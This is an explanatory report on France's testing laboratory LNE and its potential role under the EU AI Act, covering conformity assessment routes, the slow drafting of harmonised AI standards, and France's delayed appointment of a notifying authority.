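# LNE's work on AI standards and on conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

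## Which AI systems need an outside assessor, and what LNE is

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is France's national measurement and testing laboratory. It calibrates instruments, tests and certifies products, does research, trains engineers and leads the network of French laboratories responsible for the country's reference measurements. Its experts also sit on AI standards committees, and it certifies AI developers' processes and evaluates AI systems. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and some systems need a check by an independent organisation before anyone may sell or use them. LNE could become one of those organisations. The amount of work this would bring depends on how many systems need the check, and not all high-risk systems do.

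LNE is an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, a state-owned body that earns money by selling services. It therefore serves public policy while competing for certification customers. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*, LNE answers to the ministry of economy and finance, and the group has nearly 1,000 staff, 5,000 customers and 39 accreditations from Cofrac, the French accreditation committee. Its commercial revenue grew by 3% in 2025 and its certification business by 5%. In June 2025, it signed a contract with the state that sets its objectives up to 2029.

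The LNE group does some of its work through separate companies. The important one for this report is GMED, a wholly owned subsidiary that certifies medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on blood, tissue and other samples) and has offshoots near Washington and in Hong Kong. The split between LNE and GMED matters under the AI Act because an appointment as assessor belongs to the organisation that receives it, so GMED's standing in medical devices does not extend to LNE. BYCYB, a joint venture with the security firm CRYPT.ON IT, started work in August 2025 and offers cybersecurity tests, audits and certificates. LNE also owns half of Certisolis, which tests and certifies solar panels, and half of a Hong Kong company that tests consumer goods. A smaller subsidiary, LNE Développement, supplies doctoral researchers.

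### Who assesses, who appoints and who polices

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale or into use. The requirements cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems. For many systems, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control.

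Five roles are easy to mix up:

- The provider develops the system, or commissions it, and markets it under its own name. It stays responsible for the system whoever does the assessment.
- A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has appointed, and reported to the European Commission, to carry out conformity assessments under a given EU law. The provider pays it.
- The notifying authority is the national authority that assesses, appoints and monitors notified bodies. It does not assess AI systems.
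- The accreditor, in France Cofrac, makes a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a defined task. That finding can support an application to become a notified body, but it is not the appointment. LNE's 39 accreditations each have their own scope, so the total says little about AI.
- The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can order corrections or penalties.

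A country cannot have notified bodies until it has a notifying authority. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of TIC Council, the trade association of testing and certification companies, as saying that until they do so, assessors "cannot be notified, and the system cannot fully function." TIC Council's members have a commercial interest in the matter, but she is right about the law. France is among the countries that have been late.

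LNE sells voluntary certificates for AI development processes, but these do not replace a conformity assessment that the law requires.

### The two kinds of high-risk system

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. A system is high-risk for this reason if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside assessment of the product.

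The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, narrows this group. It amends the definition of a safety component, which must now be meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or must endanger them if it fails. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or does quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts. A product that needs an outside check solely for something like radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

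The same regulation moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and lawmakers write the AI requirements into the sector's own rules instead. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of industrial robots therefore follows the assessment procedure in machinery law.

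The second kind of system is high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can treat a system in these areas as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

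### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the Act specifies who does the assessment. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced only the article's third paragraph, which covers products, so the assessment routes for Annex III uses are unchanged since 2024.

The product route now takes priority, so if a system both falls under a Section A product law and appears in Annex III, the provider follows the product law. The AI requirements and an assessment of the provider's quality management system become part of whatever procedure that law prescribes. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the Official Journal. Following one gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard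 covers unless someone shows otherwise. The manufacturer of an AI product may still assess it without an outside assessor under these laws, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them (common specifications), that cover all the AI requirements.

Every AI system in Annex III except biometrics is assessed through internal control. *Article 43*, the provision as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this rule to points 2 to 8 of the annex in its second paragraph. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it designed the system as documented. No notified body takes part, even if there are no harmonised standards. AI that screens job applicants, grades exams or scores borrowers therefore reaches the market on the provider's own assessment,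 and is subject to checks by the market surveillance authority afterwards.

Biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It loses the choice in four situations, which *Article 43 conformity assessment*, another reprint, lists:

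1. No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
2. The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
3. Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
4. The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. Here the outside check covers only the restricted part.

In the notified body procedure, the assessor audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for further tests and gets access to the training and test data.

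Late standards leave providers without guidance and make an otherwise optional outside check compulsory for every biometric system, while countries are still working out who may appoint the assessors. Providers whose national government is slow may choose any notified body in the EU. A late start in France is therefore probably worse for French assessors, who lose early customers, than for French developers.

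The usual arrangement with notified bodies has two exceptions. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The second exception dates from July 2026. It applies to AI systems built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on (a model that can serve many tasks, like those behind chatbots), and to those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, is responsible for it. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

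The new regulation adds a list of codes for defining what each notified body may assess, and the list confirms how narrow the field is. Eleven codes are for product laws, three are for biometrics (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition), and a further set is for the underlying technology. There are none for employment, education or credit because, according to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), the French version of the same law, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently need such a code.

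### When the obligations start

The obligations for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III obligations were originally due to apply. The lawmakers said they delayed the obligations because standards, common specifications and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

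Systems already on the market get more time than those dates suggest, because the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the Council of the EU text, this grace period covers a type and model rather than a single unit, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The length of the grace period in practice will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. It may be shorter than it looks, since developers retrain and update AI software far more often than manufacturers redesign lifts. Even so, it gives providers a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

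### Three cases

A company that sells software for ranking job applications, for example, has no legal need for LNE or any other outside assessor. No Section A product law covers the software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment as an Annex III area, and software that ranks candidates on their personal characteristics profiles them, so it cannot use the exemption for low-risk systems. The tool is therefore high-risk, and the company assesses it through internal control. From 2 December 2027, the company must complete this assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. It may also buy a voluntary certificate from LNE to reassure customers.

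The second case is a private security firm whose cameras compare the faces of people entering a shop with a list of people the shop has banned. Annex III covers biometric systems only where other law permits their use, and data protection law may well prohibit this one. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), a copy of the annex, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a door that matches an employee's face to the photo on their badge. If the shop cameras are lawful, they fall within this category because they search for a match among many people, none of whom has presented themselves for a check.

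If harmonised standards covering the requirements exist by December 2027 and the firm has applied them in full, it can assess itself. It needs a notified body if it has applied only some of the standards, or if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist. That body's appointment must cover both remote biometric identification and image and video systems. LNE could do this work if France appointed it. If the firm built the same system for the police, the market surveillance authority would take the notified body's place.

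The third case is software that reads scans and flags suspected tumours. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess devices in those classes. Because the software is itself a product that needs an outside assessment under a Section A law, it is high-risk under the AI Act. From 2 August 2028, the notified body will check it against the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the developer goes through only one procedure. Some of those requirements may no longer apply by then, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones can be dropped where a product law already gives equal protection.

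GMED works in this market, and its position differs from LNE's. A body already appointed under a product law may assess AI requirements under that appointment, provided that the appointment process examined its independence, its competence and its staff's knowledge of AI. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union's new text is not entirely clear about how long the body may keep assessing under its old appointment. The operative article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power to assess, while the recital that explains it describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the obligations for medical devices begin in August 2028, and a body still waiting for its designation then could not rely on its old appointment. The article carries more legal weight,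 but a medical-device assessor that wants to avoid the question has good reason to apply early.

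## Writing the standards that assessments rely on

Whoever carries out a conformity assessment needs specific criteria to check the system against, but the AI Act's requirements are often general. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure or a way to measure it. Harmonised standards should supply the method. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The first, on quality management, took legal effect in October 2026. Most of the others were still drafts in summer 2026.

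### From request to Official Journal

In its February 2026 answer to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that the process starts with its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. The Commission sent its first request on AI in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and an amended one in 2025. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. Its five working groups cover strategy, operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity.

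The experts work by consensus, and much of the argument takes place in written comments. StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant*, a profile of a language-processing scientist at Inria, the French computer science institute, gives an example. During a ballot, Aufrant filed comments asking for the quality management standard to take better account of small companies, then argued for the change when the working group reviewed the comments. Dedicated discussions with small companies followed, although Aufrant says these companies remain under-represented.

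Once a draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through their national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. The Commission does not vote or write the text, but seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and explain the law to the experts.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one so far that can be traced from drafting to application. The working group on operational aspects drafted it, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* dates the enquiry to 30 October 2025. The national bodies approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it was formally adopted on 12 July and became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official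 Journal.

The Commission checks a standard after it is adopted and before citing it. Its AI Office does this with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This last criterion suits laws on products such as lifts better than the AI Act, which also regulates how providers organise their work, but the Commission still cited EN 18286.

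After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* confirms that the presumption of conformity covers only what the standard itself covers. EN 18286 is about the provider's quality management system, so a company that follows it gets no presumption that its AI system is accurate or its training data sound. A maker of biometric systems also cannot avoid a notified body by following this standard alone.

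### International texts and European ones

JTC 21 writes some standards itself and can adopt others from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC. Adopting an SC 42 text as a European standard saves work and means that companies that sell worldwide do not have to follow two methods. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public quality portal. JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in preparation.

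This works only if the international text meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the two differ on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. In ISO management standards, risk is usually the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the chance and severity of harm, including harm to people's rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and neglect the second, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 from scratch.

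JTC 21 and SC 42 share the work on other standards. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith contrasts the quality standard, which was developed in Europe, with ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, which was heading for a joint European and international ballot. The committees divide the standards for testing accuracy by technology, with JTC 21 writing the one for computer vision and SC 42 the one for language processing.

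### LNE's seat at the table

LNE takes part through AFNOR, the French national standards body. Laboratories and companies cannot join JTC 21 directly, and CEN-CENELEC refers applicants to their national body. French participants discuss the drafts in AFNOR's commission on AI, and AFNOR then presents the French position to the European and international committees and votes accordingly. Under the *Règles pour la normalisation* (2017), the rules of the French system, appointing French delegates to those committees is part of the national commissions' work.

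LNE's experts work within a national standardisation effort that has industrial goals as well as technical ones. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024) lists the goals of AFNOR's March 2021 AI roadmap as increasing French influence, promoting standards that matter to France, and drawing in small companies and researchers. AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), which has a chapter on AI, calls standardisation an instrument of power for French industry in one of its headings.

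In a March 2024 brochure, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, LNE lists itself as a member of AFNOR's AI commission, AFNOR's strategic committee for information and digital communication, a French group on industrial robotics, JTC 21 and SC 42. The brochure does not name experts, working groups or drafts, so it is evidence that LNE belongs to these bodies but not that it wrote any particular standard. In its activity report, LNE counts 80 experts on more than 100 standards committees across all its fields. It also reports that it took the chair of AFNOR's commission on quantum technologies in 2025, a more prominent role than the membership it lists for AI.

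The committees' rules make it hard for outsiders to find out more. JTC 21's document platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed them, so someone from LNE appears as AFNOR's nominee. A code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, and working documents stay inside the committees. Aufrant's work is traceable because StandICT.eu, which gave Aufrant fellowships for it, published a profile. Aufrant did that work as Inria's expert, not LNE's, though both institutions are French.

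According to the LNE report, LNE belongs to a task force on AI and digital transformation at the IEC, the international body for electrical standards. The group is to define how the CB Scheme will handle intelligent products such as medical devices, drones and surveillance cameras. Under that scheme, certification bodies in different countries accept each other's test results for electrical equipment, so manufacturers need not repeat the same tests in every market. Extending it to AI could shape how laboratories around the world test such products, but would not in itself give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

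### What a measurement laboratory can add

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The article also requires the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Metrology, the science of measurement, is LNE's field.

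Suppose a company sells software that removes people's names from court rulings before publication, and advertises it as 98% accurate. If 200 of the 10,000 words in a ruling are names, software that removes nothing at all labels 98% of the words correctly. The figure is true and worthless. To get a useful one, a tester has to settle several things beforehand:

- The task. Testers must agree on what counts as a name, for instance whether the software should remove the judge's, or that of a company called after its founder.
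- The metric. Recall is the share of real names that the software finds, and precision is the share of its removals that really were names. Low recall exposes people, while low precision makes the ruling unreadable.
- The test data. The rulings should resemble those the software will meet in use, the developer must not have trained on them, and several people should mark the names independently, to show how often even humans disagree.
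- The uncertainty. If the software finds 950 of 1,000 names, its recall is 95%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way from sampling alone. With 95 out of 100, the margin is about 4 points, and a rival that scores 93% may be just as good.

The real margin is probably wider, because names recur within a ruling, and software that misses a name once tends to miss it every time. Testing robustness means repeating the measurement on harder material, such as badly scanned pages or foreign names, and reporting how far the score falls.

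None of this settles how much accuracy is enough. A recall of 95% leaves one name in twenty exposed, and whether a court can accept that is a judgement about harm, which a laboratory can't make by measuring. A standard could set a threshold, but that would be a political choice presented as a technical one. I think it is safer for a general standard to specify how to measure accuracy and require providers to justify their level.

 

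Laboratories can also check the method itself by having several teams measure the same thing. LNE describes one such comparison that NanoMesureFrance, a network it co-founded, ran in the second half of 2025. A material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, and companies increasingly use AI to count the particles in microscope images. Sixteen members and the Joint Research Centre ran their own software on the same five samples and sets of images, which let the organisers compare manual, semi-automatic and AI-based counting. The exercise was unrelated to the AI Act, but a standard on accuracy needs this kind of trial, because its text is too vague if competent laboratories follow it and get different scores.

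### One evaluation standard, still on its way

ISO/IEC 23282 sets out evaluation methods for language-processing systems, which would include the software for court rulings. A joint working group of SC 42 is drafting it. By the time of Aufrant's latest fellowship, it had become a draft international standard, the version that normally follows working and committee drafts and goes to national bodies for a vote. StandICT.eu lists the fellowship as covering the "home stretch" of the language standards. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed ISO/IEC 23282 as under development.

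Even after ISO and IEC publish it, it will have no force under the AI Act until CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard and the Commission checks and cites it. The documented French contribution here is again Inria's. Aufrant also works on the two European drafts for computer vision. EN 18288 classifies the tasks, and EN 18281 covers how to evaluate systems that perform them.

### Why the standards are late

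The table shows where the main texts stood in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, with the later citation of EN 18286 added.

| Subject | Standard | Written by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Published; cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | SC 42 | Draft |
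| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Evaluating language processing | ISO/IEC 23282 | SC 42 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | JTC 21 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | JTC 21 | Draft |

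The delay has several causes. The experts began work while lawmakers were still changing the law. The subject is also unusual for product standards. In written answers to a campaign group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might look like a new challenge. Engineers agree much less on how to specify freedom from discrimination than on how to specify the strength of a cable. Aufrant adds that JTC 21 has too few experts for everything the Commission asked for, and has been recruiting and training new ones.

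Some of the early drafts were also not good enough. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. The European Commission reports problems with their technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. These problems are slow to fix because a change to one standard can force changes in others.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A month later, at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards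 supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards".

Even with the postponed deadlines, time is short. A draft moving at the pace of EN 18286 would have to enter public enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to take effect before the obligations for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, and even that would leave developers no time to apply it. The Commission could write common specifications instead, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it might issue guidance, which would help providers but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

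### Who sits on the committees

Relying on a small group of active experts to speed up the work adds to an existing concern about who those experts are. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open up minutes and working documents.

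The European Commission answered by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that companies are the standards' main users and have expertise the work needs. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

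In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, citing a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Non-industry groups also hold some important positions. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286.

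The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its results are on a platform closed to the public and its "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which the complainant wanted disclosed. A headcount is also a poor measure of who has the paid time to draft text and attend every meeting. LNE is hard to categorise because it is a public body that could gain certification customers from demanding standards. This is an interest like any other, but it is no reason to keep testing laboratories out, since they know which requirements an assessor can really check.

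The dispute over secrecy is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission says this applies only after citation, so drafts and minutes can stay closed. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to documents from the drafting stage.

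Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested that it press the standards bodies for more openness, but CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. Unless they change those rules, outsiders cannot verify the complainant's charge or the Commission's majority, or see what LNE's experts have proposed.

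## Appointing the assessors: France's choices and LNE's position

A standard sets out what an assessor should check, but only a member state can give the assessor legal authority to do it. Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act set out the appointment procedure (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). By early December 2026, the French government had published a plan for its authorities and drafted two bills, but the French Parliament had passed neither. LNE therefore has to wait, however competent it is.

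### From application to listing

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. LNE therefore cannot avoid a delay in France by applying in another country. Its application must describe the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess.

An applicant usually proves its competence with an accreditation certificate showing that it meets the requirements of Article 31. In France, Cofrac would issue the certificate. The applicant needs permanent staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data, sound procedures, adequate cybersecurity, and insurance unless the state carries the liability. An applicant without a certificate can instead send documentary evidence, which the notifying authority must verify. An established laboratory can also support its application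 with documents from appointments under other EU laws.

A member state may leave the assessment and later monitoring of applicants to its national accreditation body. The notifying authority must still send the notification, and the officials who decide on it must not be the people who assessed the applicant. The authority may not sell conformity assessments or consultancy.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic system. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. The new body can start work if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member state and the applicant, then decides whether the appointment is justified.

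The Commission lists notified bodies, and what each may assess, in its NANDO database. Each body has one identification number for all the EU laws it works under, so the number next to a CE mark doesn't show whether the body is appointed under the AI Act. To find out, a buyer has to look up the body's NANDO entry.

The notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw an appointment if the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence it doubts. If the member state does not correct the problem, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the appointment.

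Regulation 2026/1744 added the scope codes to this procedure and gave product-law assessors temporary power to check AI requirements. Because of the codes, a body appointed for emotion recognition is not automatically appointed for remote identification. The European Commission's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025), the proposal behind the regulation, gave delays in designating national authorities and assessors as one reason for acting. The Commission also wanted organisations that need appointments under both the AI Act and a product law to make a single application.

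### A plan that needs Parliament

France was late from the start, like most of the EU. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law. Thirteen, including France, had not even announced their authorities. The survey attributes the French delay to reported difficulties in dividing powers between existing administrations.

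On 9 September 2025, two directorates of the economy ministry, the DGCCRF and the DGE (2025), set out the government's scheme. The DGE, which handles business policy, would coordinate strategy and represent France on the EU's AI Board. The DGCCRF, which enforces consumer protection and anti-fraud rules, would coordinate the authorities' daily work and be the single point of contact.

*EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis of the French plan, counts seventeen authorities responsible for market surveillance. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, covers the most areas with fifteen, followed by the DGCCRF with fourteen and the media regulator Arcom with seven. Many of these areas are shared. The plan creates no new regulator, so most companies would deal with one they already know. But the authorities would need to coordinate a good deal, because two of them could investigate the same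 product.

The table sets some of the scheme's choices beside the assessment routes in Article 43.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Who would check it afterwards in France |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system for a private company | Provider or notified body | CNIL |
| Biometric system for police or border control | Provider or market surveillance authority | CNIL |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Provider | CNIL |
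| Credit scoring by a bank | Provider | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessor | Notified body under medical device law | ANSM, the medicines and devices agency, and DGCCRF |

The scheme assigns AI in machinery to the labour and agriculture ministries and the DGCCRF, but this is already out of date because machinery has since moved to Section B of Annex I.

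For LNE, the more important gap is that the scheme does not name a notifying authority. Without one, the seventeen authorities could begin checking products, but nobody could appoint the assessors.

Parliament must also approve the scheme. The government planned to seek this approval through its November 2025 bill adapting French law to a range of EU rules, a type of bill known as a DDADUE. However, *EU AI Act Implementation* reports that the government removed the provisions designating the AI authorities before submitting the bill. A French Sénat report lists adaptations to the EU rules on AI systems among the bill's digital provisions, so some AI measures remained.

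Even this slimmer bill progressed slowly. The Senate's economic affairs committee approved it on 4 February 2026, according to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026). The full Senate adopted it at first reading two weeks later. The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which normally limits a bill to one reading in each chamber, but it was still not law on 3 December 2026, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*.

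The government started again with a new DDADUE bill, which the economy minister presented to the cabinet on 25 November 2026, according to Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). actuEL DJ counts 52 articles in the bill, on subjects including the AI Act, foreign investment and environmental crime, so it could stall over matters unrelated to AI.

The government's choice of notifying authority, and any task given to Cofrac, should be in the bill itself. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* lists the text with its explanatory statement, impact study and the opinion of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws. Parliament can still amend the bill.

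The EU rules leave France two main ways to organise the work. A ministry or agency could decide on appointments and rely on Cofrac to assess and monitor the applicants. The authority could instead examine applicants' evidence itself, which would require hiring people who understand both AI and certification. The first option looks more practical because France already has an accreditor and has struggled to divide up the work. It would also spare French applicants the longer objection period.

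France has little time for another failed attempt. The obligations for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, about a year after the cabinet meeting, and the previous bill had been pending for longer than that. A presidential election in spring 2027 will also take up parliamentary time. If Parliament passed the new bill at the end of June 2027, five months would remain for the notifying authority to set up its procedures, for Cofrac or the authority to examine the applicants, and for the other member states to have their two weeks or two months to object. A French body could begin assessing its first biometric system only after these steps.

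### When the police are the customer

Even if France appointed LNE as a notified body, LNE would not assess biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum uses, because the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for those. Under the September 2025 scheme, that authority would be the CNIL, which DGCCRF and DGE put in charge of biometrics, law enforcement and border control. Any later law is likely to keep this choice, because for these uses the AI Act requires member states to choose their data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, and the CNIL already supervises how the French police handle personal data. For systems that EU institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role.

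A company that sells face recognition cameras to the police could still choose internal control if it had fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise the CNIL would have to carry out the whole assessment and decide whether to issue a certificate.

This arrangement keeps a commercial assessor, paid by the provider, away from some of the most intrusive uses of AI. But if the cameras later misidentified people, the CNIL would be investigating a system it had approved, and ordering its withdrawal would amount to admitting a mistake. Separate teams for certification and enforcement would reduce this conflict of interest, but the same leadership could still make the final decisions.

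The CNIL would also need engineers who can test face recognition. The scheme assigns technical support for all the authorities to ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency) and PEReN (a government centre of expertise on digital platforms), but gives LNE no such role. The CNIL might still buy tests from a laboratory, but it would decide on the certificate itself.

### Where LNE and GMED stand

By 3 December 2026, Parliament had passed neither bill, so neither LNE nor GMED could have become a notified body under the AI Act through the French legislation. They cannot apply until France has a notifying authority. This conclusion rests on the state of French law and can be checked in the NANDO database once appointments begin. NANDO lists only bodies that a member state has notified, so it will not show whether either organisation has applied.

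A body appointed under another law is not necessarily authorised to assess AI systems under the AI Act. LNE, for example, is a notified body for measuring instruments, but the law on those instruments is not among the product laws in Annex I of the Act. Although the appointment is evidence that LNE can run a regulated assessment, it does not authorise LNE to assess a face recognition system.

GMED's appointments are more relevant to AI, because the AI requirements for medical devices will be part of the medical device assessment. To do that work itself, LNE would first need an appointment under the Medical Device Regulation. Experts from the Commission and other member states help examine applicants for that appointment. LNE would also be duplicating a business it already owns through GMED.

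GMED is therefore the more likely assessor of medical AI, but it still has to apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If France still has no notifying authority by then, GMED might be unable to file the application that EU law requires, even though it already has the customers, unless the authorities let it apply through the medical device agency.

LNE could still contribute as a subcontractor. The AI Act allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, the subcontractor meets the same requirements and the notifying authority knows about the arrangement. For instance, GMED could have LNE measure how a diagnostic program performs on blurred scans. GMED would remain fully responsible for the work and the certificate.

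GMED's medical appointment does not help with biometrics outside policing and migration, but LNE's experience in testing AI would be relevant to an application for appointment. This is the clearest opportunity for LNE itself, though it could remain small because internal control lets providers assess their own systems.

### LNE's other roles and the independence rules

LNE would bring an unusual mix of interests to the work. It helps write AI standards and sells evaluations to developers. It belongs to INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, through which the state coordinates LNE, ANSSI, PEReN and the computer science institute Inria. In April 2025, it joined the EU AI Office's group of evaluators. Through the European project NoLeFa, it also builds tools for market surveillance authorities. LNE could help write a standard, test a developer's prototype against it,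 certify the finished system and supply the tool that an authority later uses to check that system.

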